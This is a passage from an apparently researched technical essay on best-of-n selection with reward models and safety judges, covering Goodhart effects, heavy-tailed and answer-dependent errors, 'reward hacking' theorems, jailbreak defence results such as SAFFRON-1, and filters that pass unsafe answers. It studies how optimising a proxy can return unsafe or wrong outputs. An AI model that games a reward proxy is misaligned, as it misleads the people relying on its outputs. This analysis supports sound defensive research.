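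- If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential and true quality has no upper limit, the average quality of those answers grows without limit.

Safety has an upper limit if each answer counts as either safe or unsafe. *Whether or Where?*, by Gui and colleagues, proves a version of the theorem for quality with such limits. Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe, and safe answers score 1 and unsafe answers score 0 before the error is added. The theorem then gives the following results.

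| Distribution of the error | Unsafe rate as *n* grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal | falls to 0% |
| Laplace with scale 1 (an exponential tail) | levels off at 3.9% |
| Student's *t* (a heavy tail) | falls, then returns to 10% |

Quality can take very many draws to start falling. In simulations with up to 512 draws, it began to fall in every case where the error followed a *t* distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the cases with the heaviest tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is still technically heavy, so the theorem guarantees an eventual fall, but none appeared within 512 draws.

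*Catastrophic Goodhart* takes its title from a result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence. One such model raises the total probability of answers scoring above a very high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*. These answers alone add about *c* to the average. For example, if the chance of exceeding *t* was originally 1/*t*³ and *c* is 100, the KL divergence is about 0.2 nats when *t* is ten thousand. It falls to about 0.003 nats when *t* is a million, for at least as large a gain in score.

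This result doesn't require independence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change it, so the high score reflects no real improvement. But Kwa and colleagues prove only that such models exist, and they don't think training would necessarily produce them.

They then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B Chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the results were less clear but still consistent with a light tail. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average score by only a few hundredths, a far smaller gain per nat than ordinary selection gives. Both reward models are small by current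 standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Light tails leave a puzzle. If reward models have light-tailed errors and the errors are independent of quality, the gold score in the OpenAI experiments shouldn't have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think that independence is the assumption that fails. (They allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

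A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* raised the same objection with an example. A competent reviewer can usually tell a good research proposal from a bad one, but the reviewer's judgment stops tracking quality when a proposal is full of skilful manipulation. The same property that makes the proposal bad also raises its score, so the error doesn't behave like noise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on quality in this way.

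A judge whose scores are correct on average at every level of quality can still select badly if its scores are more erratic for some answers than for others. Gui and colleagues analyze normally distributed errors whose spread varies with quality. In this case, the highest scores come from the quality level with the widest spread, because a wide spread produces more extreme values than a better average does. If that level is the worst one, selection ends up returning the worst answers. In four of six simulated settings where noise was greatest for bad answers, the quality of the selected answer rose and then fell as more samples were drawn, and in the worst of these it finished below random choice. One of the failing judges ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

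*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) divides answers into correct and incorrect, and treats best-of-*n* as a contest between the highest score in each group. The same analysis applies directly to safe and unsafe answers. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed, with averages μₛ and μᵤ and standard deviations σₛ and σᵤ. Drawing a second sample makes a safe selection more likely if μₛ is greater than μᵤ. But as *n* grows, the highest score increasingly comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the averages are. If safe answers score better on average but unsafe answers' scores vary more, selection improves safety at first and eventually returns almost only unsafe answers.

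They estimate the number of draws at which the two maximum scores meet as

*n*\* = exp( (μₛ − μᵤ)² / 2(σᵤ − σₛ)² ).

If safe answers' scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the judge ranks 87% of pairs correctly and *n*\* is about 3,000. Raising the unsafe standard deviation to 2 reduces pairwise accuracy only to 81%, but it reduces *n*\* to about 7. The formula is a rough guide and doesn't account for how common unsafe answers are. If only one in ten answers is unsafe, the crossover comes later because there are many more safe answers that could score highly.

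Nobody seems to have measured these spreads for a safety judge. Unsafe answers may vary more than refusals, which tend to look alike. They range from crude abuse to detailed, polite and well-organised instructions, and a reward model trained on helpfulness as well as harmlessness might score such instructions highly.

### Is a rise and fall unavoidable?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which covers best-of-*n* and several related methods. It states that, for any measure of true quality with an upper and a lower limit, the average true quality of the selected answer either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once.

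That leaves four possible curves: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Because steady improvement is one of them, the theorem doesn't show that the curve must eventually fall, despite its title. It would let developers stop at the first sign of decline, because a curve that has started to fall won't recover.

Even this is too strong. Suppose an answer is safe only if its score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles, or in the top 1%. The chance that best-of-*n* returns a safe answer is

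0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 41% with one answer, 63% with three, 29% with 25, and 63% again with 100. The curve changes direction twice, even though safety here can only be 0 or 1 and so meets the theorem's conditions. The gap in the proof seems to be in its last step, which applies a result about averages of one fixed function to a function that changes with *n*.

Gui and colleagues prove a weaker statement. The best-of-*n* curve can't have more turns than a plot of answers' average true quality against their rank on the proxy score, from lowest to highest. In the counterexample, safety rises, drops and rises again with rank, so the best-of-*n* curve can turn twice. In the example that opened this section, safety rises once and drops once, so the unsafe rate can turn only once, and after it starts rising it doesn't fall again.

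If average quality rises with reward-model rank to a single peak and then falls all the way to the top rank, the selected answer's average quality must rise and then fall as the number of samples, *n*, grows, provided that two samples do better than one. If quality never falls with rank, more samples never make the selected answer worse on average. When *n* is very large, the selected answer is about as good on average as the top-ranked answers, so selection ends up worse than picking an answer at random if those answers are worse than average.

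Khalaf and colleagues infer the curve's early direction from the lowest ranks alone. That doesn't work in general for best-of-*n*, because the change from one sample to two depends on the whole ranking.

Even if quality has a single peak for each prompt, the peaks can fall at different ranks, so the average over all prompts can have several peaks. A developer who sees the average decline can't be sure that it will keep declining, or that quality has declined for every kind of prompt.

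The experiments in the same paper do show the rise and fall. In one, the researchers collected 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true scores for the top few per cent only, leaving the rest perfect. True quality still peaked and then fell as *n* grew. In another they trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on preferences from a larger reward model, and some of these proxies failed in the same way without any tampering. (The paper also offers a method, HedgeTune, for choosing *n*.)

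### How often real reward models fail at the top

The proxies in these experiments were small or deliberately damaged, and published reward models appear to do better. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using a public collection with 32 answers per prompt that a program or an answer key can mark as right or wrong. Failures in the upper tail were rare, and all of them were in code generation.

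The researchers also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of maths questions, and let four reward models choose among them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically reliable fall, even with all 256 answers to choose from. It clearly fell when the researchers hid the question from one of the reward models. On the harder problem set, that model's accuracy peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. When the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder instead of leaving it out, the fall was no longer statistically reliable. The unfamiliar input format may therefore have reduced accuracy as much as the missing information did.

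This is fairly good news for anyone who uses best-of-16 with a decent reward model. It is weaker evidence about harmful requests, because a wrong answer to a maths problem is usually a mistake, while a harmful answer can be well written and exactly what the user asked for. The number of answers sampled also limits what these tests could find. If only the 0.1% of answers that the reward model scores highest were bad, a bad answer would be selected about 3% of the time with 32 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000.

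## How much does a stronger reward model help?

A developer whose reward model ranks some harmful answers near the top can sample fewer answers or get a better one. A better reward model usually takes more labelled comparisons, cleaner labels or more parameters, and some of these help much more than others.

### More comparisons, smaller gains

OpenAI's 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help but didn't yield a clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues looked for such a formula using newer open models. Their gold model is a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The researchers paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. They trained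 proxies on sets ranging from 600 comparisons, which cover only two prompts, to all 300,000.

To test the proxies, they had the chat model write 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They tried many values of *n* for each proxy and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached. The gain over a single answer at that peak followed

peak gain = *a* + *b*√(log *M*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes. A formula with √*M* accounted for 80%, and one with *M* itself for 57%.

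The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. By this formula, a proxy trained on about 10,000 comparisons already has half of the improvement that separates 600 comparisons from 300,000. A further improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well and puts that last figure at 150 million, which is hardly more practical. (With clean labels, the larger proxies fitted the square-root version significantly better.)

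These are gains at the best *n*, which the researchers could find because they had gold scores. A developer without gold scores may choose an *n* that is too small or too large and gain less.

To see why the gains slow down, suppose the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and only a share *p* are relevant to any one prompt. The best of *m* normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log *m*) better than a random one, so even a judge that makes perfect use of the comparisons can't gain more than about σ√(2 log(2*pM*)). A limit of *K* nats on the KL divergence also caps the gain at σ√(2*K*), and the lower of the two caps applies. Because the divergence under best-of-*n* grows with log *n*, the number of draws worth taking grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant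 comparisons.

The theory assumes that the judge learns nothing about an answer that appears in no comparison, whereas a real reward model generalises from some answers to others. The normal distribution is also only an approximation, since the gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones in all four prompts that the researchers examined. Finally, the theory only sets a ceiling, so it explains why gains level off but not why the gold score falls when *n* is too large.

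The new formula mostly describes something different from the formula in the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which describes how the gold score changes with *n* for one fixed proxy. The two studies' results do seem to conflict for small datasets. The 2022 proxies did little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons, but the new formula fits closely from 600 comparisons upwards, which makes a similar threshold unlikely. This may be because the newer proxies started from much better language models.

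### The cost of wrong labels

Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy labels. They drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the worse answer won in 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peak gain still grew with √(log *M*), although the fit was looser, at 95.1% for the smallest proxy.

As a rough estimate, if the errors were spread evenly over the pairs, each noisy label would carry about 8% as much information as a clean one, so 300,000 noisy labels would be worth about 24,000 clean ones. On the fitted curve, that reduction would lose a little over a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The real loss is probably smaller, because Bradley–Terry labels are wrong mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does the least harm.

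### Why a perfect ranking can train a model slowly

The study also replaced best-of-*n* with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which the sampling model reaches the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. The results followed the same curve. Real training can take a very long time to reach that trade-off, and the time depends on something that accuracy doesn't measure.

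A perfect ranking is all that best-of-*n* needs, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ by enough. In the simplified language model that Razin and colleagues use in some of their proofs, each possible answer *y* has its own adjustable weight. Leaving aside the KL penalty, training changes that weight at a rate of

*p*(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − average *r*),

where *p*(*y*) is the answer's current probability and *r*(*y*) its score. Suppose a reward model ranks all the likely answers perfectly but gives them scores between 0.50 and 0.51. An answer with a probability of 10% then changes at a rate of at most 0.001. Another reward model gives a score of 1 to that answer, which happens to be a good one, and 0 to all others. It fails to rank almost every pair, since nearly all of them tie, but the good answer's weight now rises at a rate of 0.09.

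Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any starting model of this simplified kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes true quality improve arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it improve much faster. They prove only that such reward models exist, not that accurate ones usually lead to slow improvement.

They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between Pythia's own answers and comparisons between answers from a public collection. For a sixth, they narrowed the gaps between the true scores, which kept the ranking perfect but reduced the reward variance (the spread of the scores). They first put all the reward models on a common scale so that differences in variance wouldn't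 just reflect different units.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on the public collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the public collection only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

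The squeezed reward model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model did better than the true scores. The gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so it may not hold in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

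The less accurate reward models also lost their advantage with longer training, when true quality levelled off sooner under them and could start to fall. More accurate reward models typically reached the same true quality with less KL divergence from the starting model.

High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every language model tested. But it was inaccurate, so the increase didn't carry over to true quality. The best of the four depended on which language model was being trained.

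### Three reward models on the same maths problems

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) compared reward models for selecting answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The reward models included one from OpenAssistant, an open project that published its data in 2023, and two from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 family, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

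With all three reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as *n* grew. The OpenAssistant model did best despite its age, but its accuracy still fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% with 512 answers. It did worse on harder material, where accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a set of difficult maths problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

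The reward model's bias toward long worked solutions seems to explain much of this. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between the two men's amounts. A long solution halved David's amount instead of Sarah's to find Raymond's, and got 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model scored it higher than 99.8% of the answers. On another problem, it ranked a short, correct solution 976th out of 1,000.

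The long solution also ignored an instruction to put the final number after four hash marks, and Yu and colleagues report that many answers contained the right number in the wrong format. Part of the measured fall therefore probably comes from formatting, and the figures may exaggerate how often selection picked bad reasoning. Still, preferring answers that ignore an explicit instruction is a mistake in a judge, and it could matter for safety.

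Gui and colleagues found no reliable fall with up to 256 answers per maths problem when their four reward models saw the full question. The difference may come from the reward models, the sampling model or the strictness of the marking. Whatever the cause, a value of *n* that works with one reward model may not be safe with another, even on the same kind of problem.

Weaker judges had produced the same rise and fall before. In an informal experiment in 2024, a small language model wrote solutions to maths problems, and a classifier trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones chose among them. As the model wrote more solutions, accuracy often rose at first and then fell.

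### Can a benchmark identify the better selector?

Comparing reward models by drawing hundreds of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so most developers look at benchmark scores instead. The findings of two 2025 studies seem to conflict on whether those scores are a good substitute.

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance under best-of-16. This corresponds to an *r*² of 0.76, which means that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for 76% of the variation in performance. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 reward models on mathematics and found *r*² values as low as 0.01 for a benchmark built like the maths part of the original RewardBench.

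Kim and colleagues measured how badly each reward model over-optimises. They had it select from up to 1,024 answers, then plotted its score and the true result against the distance from the sampling model. Their measure is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one. Zero means the reward model's score and the true result rise together. The measure closely tracked accuracy under best-of-64 and tracked the results of reinforcement learning with an *r*² above 0.7. But measuring one reward model took more than 500,000 model runs, so they looked for a benchmark that needed less compute and would predict the result.

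The comparison included 16 designs, each with its own way of choosing right and wrong answers. The ranges below cover two sampling models and two definitions of the truth.

| Right answer | Wrong answers to beat | *r*² with over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without chat training | 0.01–0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same version of GPT-4 | 0.11–0.18 |
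| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.60–0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled copies of one answer | 0.07–0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.74–0.92 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.80–0.94 |

The first design resembles the original RewardBench. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and its wrong answers tend to be much longer, so a reward model can pass by preferring short answers, without checking any mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions in a machine's style removes much of this difference in length. Adding wrong answers from several models then tests whether the reward model can reject different kinds of mistake, which it has to do when it selects from a large sample. Restyled copies of one wrong answer add little because they all contain the same mistake.

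RewardBench 2 is close to the better designs in this table. Most of its items set one right answer against three wrong ones, and the answers come from 20 models. So the two studies mostly agree, and the original RewardBench's design explains much of their apparent conflict. The number and variety of reward models probably explain some of the rest. Malik and colleagues included 113 reward models of very different quality, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A correlation of 0.87 over the whole range doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can pick the best of five strong candidates, which is harder than telling strong models from weak ones.

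Even a well-designed benchmark can mislead if its answers differ from those of the model in use. Of the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, the most accurate on the public collection was the least accurate on Pythia's own answers, and vice versa. If their accuracies on Pythia's answers also held for pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, and the model answered unsafely 10% of the time, the two-draw formula gives the following result. The reward model that scored lowest on the public collection would remove 29% of unsafe answers, and the one that scored highest would remove 16%.

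Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues got about equally good results there from well-matched reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark purely to predict over-optimisation. One design predicted over-optimisation with an *r*² near 0.9, but it predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well (0.74) than some other designs (above 0.83).

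Neither study tested whether a reward model's safety score on a benchmark predicts how well it selects answers to harmful requests. This is plausible, because scores on the maths items in RewardBench 2 were especially good at predicting how well reward models selected answers to maths and coding tasks.

### Which kinds of weakness are tolerable?

A reward model can be weak because it is small, was trained on little data, or had noisy or biased labels. The evidence suggests that small size, limited data and noisy labels are often tolerable, within limits.

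A reward model's size seems to matter less for safety than for other skills. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the same language models. The larger ones scored 3 to 4 points higher overall, but the smaller ones scored slightly higher on the safety items.

| Starting model | Overall score, 8B | Overall score, 70B | Safety score, 8B | Safety score, 70B |
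|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.8 | 76.1 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 68.2 | 72.2 | 89.8 | 86.9 |

Recognising that a request calls for a refusal probably takes less ability than checking a proof. It would be unwise to expect the same result from a judge with a few million parameters, and the comparison doesn't cover very large *n*, where the larger proxies in the 2022 experiments did better.

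Limited training data is tolerable once there are several thousand relevant comparisons. If only 1% of a set of 300,000 comparisons concern dangerous requests, a reward model may learn little more about safety from the full set than from those 3,000 alone. Adding another 300,000 comparisons of everyday conversations would barely help. If labeling errors are random, they have a similar effect to having fewer labels, and a developer can compensate by collecting more.

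Collecting more labels does not help when the labels are biased, because the reward model only learns the bias more thoroughly. If a third of the labels are wrong because labellers consistently preferred polite answers to safe ones, the reward model will learn to prefer polite answers. The bias can also be hard to detect. The weak judge described earlier makes random errors with nine times the variance of true quality, yet its picks from 16 answers are still 0.56 standard deviations better than a random answer. A second judge could also be biased towards bad answers, so that its score equals the weak judge's score minus 1.5 times the true quality.

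The two judges' scores still have a correlation of 0.88. When the second judge picks from 16 answers, its picks score 1.56 standard deviations above average on the weak judge's scale, close to the 1.77 for the weak judge's own picks. But the true quality of the second judge's picks is 0.29 standard deviations below that of a random answer. In a similar test in the 2024 maths experiment, the judge slightly favoured wrong solutions, and accuracy fell a long way before the weak classifier's score dropped.

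A developer who audited the second judge against the first would therefore see little reason to worry. They would probably find the problem if they had reliable people rate a few hundred of the selected answers and as many random ones.

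## Does selection make answers to harmful requests safer in practice?

The most direct test is to have a safety judge choose among a chatbot's answers to harmful requests, then count how many of the chosen answers are harmful. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *SAFFRON-1* on Llama 3 8B, an open chatbot from 2024, using a well-known jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safety training). Their judge was Llama Guard 3 1B, a guard classifier about an eighth of the chatbot's size.

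Using a small judge to select answers made a much larger chatbot considerably safer, but many attacks still worked. With no defence, the attack succeeded on 89.7% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts. When the judge picked the best of 32 answers, the success rate fell to 58.2%. On 200 dangerous or offensive prompts from another set, it fell from 66.0% to 28.5%.

### Selecting on a safety score

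Qiu and colleagues also tried two tree searches, more elaborate methods that had worked well for maths problems. Both use the judge while the answer is still being written. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps those the judge scores highest. Monte Carlo tree search also looks ahead before choosing a continuation. At a budget of about 90 TFLOP (90 trillion arithmetic operations), the attack success rate was around 0.5 with best-of-*n*, 0.7 with beam search and 0.8 with Monte Carlo tree search.

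The tree searches did worse because they use so much of the compute budget on the judge. Best-of-*n* calls the judge once per answer, whereas a tree search calls it for every candidate continuation. Increasing beam search from two to four continuations per step lowered attack success from 0.78 to 0.56 but raised computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

These comparisons come from a tenth of the HEx-PHI prompts. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests the subset had 32 prompts. A rate near 0.5 would then have a standard error of about 0.09. The ranking still held on the full sets, where every method had the same budget as best-of-32.

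| Method | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-*n* | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

SAFFRON-1, the paper's own method, is a beam search with a judge that needs less compute. The researchers trained a version of Llama Guard to predict, in a single call, the score the original would give after each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It learned from four million of the original's scores, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes.

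If every HEx-PHI prompt had the same 89.7% chance of a harmful answer, 32 draws would include at least one harmless answer 97% of the time, so a perfect judge would cut attack success to about 3%. The measured rate was 58.2%, so the judge often chose badly or many prompts almost never got a harmless answer. SAFFRON-1 cut attack success to 33.6% with a wider search, so the chatbot could produce acceptable answers to at least some of the prompts on which best-of-32 failed. For those prompts, steering an answer as it is written may work better than relying on chance to produce a good one.

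The same safety model may also have both selected the answers and judged whether attacks succeeded, since Llama Guard 3 1B is the only one the paper names. If so, harmful answers that it wrongly passed would count as successes for the defence, and the true attack success rates would be higher than the reported ones. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen words, and a longer answer can open with a disclaimer of that length and then comply. The fall in attack success is large enough that some of it is probably real, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figures.

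### Filter and resample

Many developers use a guard classifier in a simpler way. They draw an answer, return it if the classifier passes it, and otherwise draw again. Suppose a share *p* of the answers to a prompt are unsafe, and the classifier passes a share *f* of the unsafe answers and a share *t* of the safe ones. Then

unsafe share of accepted answers = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

With *p* = 0.2, *f* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.95, 1,000 draws contain 200 unsafe answers, 20 of which pass, and 800 safe ones, 760 of which pass. The unsafe share of the accepted answers is 20/780, or 2.6%. The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula because the program returns the first answer that passes, and that answer is equally likely to be unsafe whether it was drawn first or fiftieth.

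The filter multiplies the ratio of unsafe to safe answers by *f*/*t*, which in the example takes it from 1:4 to 1:38, an unsafe share of 2.6%. Halving the false-pass rate *f* to 0.05 would cut that share to 1.3%, while raising *t* to 1, so that every safe answer passes, would only cut it to 2.4%.

Extra draws make the chatbot more useful but slightly less safe, because fewer requests end without an accepted answer. If the program drew once and gave a stock refusal whenever the filter rejected the answer, 2% of users would get an unsafe answer, 76% a safe one and 22% the refusal. With unlimited draws, 2.6% would get an unsafe answer and 97.4% a safe one.

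The cost is much higher for prompts that the model nearly always answers unsafely. If *p* is 1, a single draw followed by a stock refusal lets through an unsafe answer 10% of the time. Ten draws let one through 65% of the time, and with no limit on draws the filter eventually passes one. (This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent from draw to draw. A classifier that reliably recognises everything the model writes for that prompt would do better.)

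Stroebl and colleagues measured the same effect in programming. They generated 200 programs for each task, accepted the first one that passed a short list of tests, and used a longer list to check whether it was correct. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the programs accepted later were for harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

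They also gave each correct program a value of 1, each accepted wrong program a penalty, and a task with no accepted program a value of 0. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

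Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among the accepted ones, even though Iyengar found that GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the short tests far more often than Vicuna-7B's did, 31% of the time against 1.5%. Both can be true because a weak model can write many more wrong programs and far fewer correct ones. If GPT-4o got 10% of programs wrong and Vicuna 90%, and every correct program passed, then by the formula 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, against 12% of Vicuna's.

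Stroebl and colleagues argue that the limit applies in any field where the checker sometimes accepts bad answers, although their experiments cover only code. Chatbots differ mainly in that they can easily return a stock refusal instead. If a harmful answer does *c* times as much damage as a safe answer does good, an accepted answer is worth returning only when its chance of being unsafe is below 1/(1 + *c*). If that chance is 2.6%, *c* must be below 38. When a request is plainly harmful, a sampled refusal is hardly better than a stock one, so there is little to gain from drawing again. Resampling makes more sense when the filter has rejected a good answer to a harmless request.

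### Ranking the answers that pass

A developer who generates many answers will usually want the best of those that pass a safety filter, and may use an ordinary reward model to choose it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this combination of filter and reward model. If no answer passes the filter, the program returns none of them. The paper uses "safety hacking" to mean returning an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

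Selection can make answers less safe in two stages, which the paper calls contamination and amplification. First, some unsafe answers wrongly pass the filter and enter the pool. The reward model may then score those answers above the safe ones. A random choice from the pool would return unsafe answers only in proportion to their number, but a reward model that gives high scores to detailed, compliant answers can select unsafe ones much more often.

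To calculate how often, let *S*(*x*) be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and gets a reward above *x*, and let *U*(*x*) be the same chance for an unsafe draw. For any thresholds *x* and *y*, the probability of returning an unsafe answer from *n* draws is at least

(1 − *S*(*x*))ⁿ − (1 − *S*(*x*) − *U*(*x*))ⁿ

and at most

1 − (1 − *U*(*y*))ⁿ + (1 − *S*(*y*) − *U*(*y*))ⁿ.

The lower bound on the unsafe rate is the probability that at least one unsafe answer in the pool scores above *x* and no safe one does, since the selected answer must then be unsafe. The upper bound is one minus the probability that at least one safe answer scores above *y* and no unsafe one does, since the selected answer must then be safe.

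If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the lower bound is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, almost the same rise as in the earlier example of a judge with errors at the top of its ranking. Suppose instead that 5% of draws are safe answers that pass the filter and score above some high reward, while 0.05% are unsafe answers that do the same. With 100 draws, the upper bound is then 5.4%. The result depends on which kind of answer the pool is likely to contain at the highest rewards, and the filter's overall accuracy doesn't determine that.

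Wachi and colleagues use an extreme case to prove that low average error doesn't guarantee safety when *n*, the number of sampled answers, is large enough. A model gives an unsafe answer with probability ε, the filter passes it, and the reward model scores it slightly above the only safe answer. As ε shrinks, the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero. But the chance of returning the unsafe answer is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so when ε is one in a thousand, it reaches 95% after about 3,000 draws. The case is constructed, so it doesn't show that real judges fail this way.

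They also simulated a less extreme case, in which 39% of sampled answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the other 60% fail. Safe answers that pass have a true quality of 0.8, and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. It ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one 72% of the time, which would be enough for selection to help with two answers in the pool.

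Among requests that got an answer, the unsafe rate rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192, while average true quality fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random from the same pool kept the unsafe rate near its starting value, so the false passes alone didn't cause the rise. When the researchers reduced the noise for unsafe answers to 0.2, the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 draws. With noise of 0.6, it reached 70% at 8,192 draws. This is the effect of unequal spreads described earlier, here among answers that had already passed a filter.

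### Two reward models behind the same filter

In their test on a real chatbot, Wachi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 893 harmful requests from three public test sets. They set aside 179 of the requests for calibration. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered out answers with a safety score below 0.95, a fairly strict threshold. Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, ranked the answers that passed. The researchers used the classifier that comes with HarmBench to determine which answers were actually unsafe.

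The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256 draws. The researchers then replaced Beaver with a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and kept the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels. This time the unsafe rate fell to 6.8%.

An unsafe answer can reach the user because no safe answer passed the filter, or because an unsafe answer outscored every safe one. With a single draw, an unsafe answer has no safe one to outscore, so all the unsafe answers belong in the first row of this table.

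| How the unsafe answer was returned | 1 draw | 256 draws, Beaver | 256 draws, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer in the pool | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (rounded separately) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

In the first row, the pool contained at least one safe answer for all but 1.6% of the requests that got an answer, so a perfect ranker would have cut the unsafe rate by more than four-fifths. Skywork achieved about a third of that reduction. Beaver made the returned answers 47% more likely to be unsafe than a single filtered draw.

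Beaver's purpose probably explains part of the difference. Its developers trained it to score helpfulness and trained a separate model to score harm, so its training gives it little basis for lowering the score of a harmful answer that passes the filter. Among the answers that passed, Beaver gave more of its very high scores to unsafe ones, while Skywork gave more to safe ones. Skywork's result also shows that ranking can do better than filter-and-resample, whose unsafe rate for a given prompt stays the same however many answers it draws. A ranker can improve on that rate if its scores carry some safety information that the filter missed.

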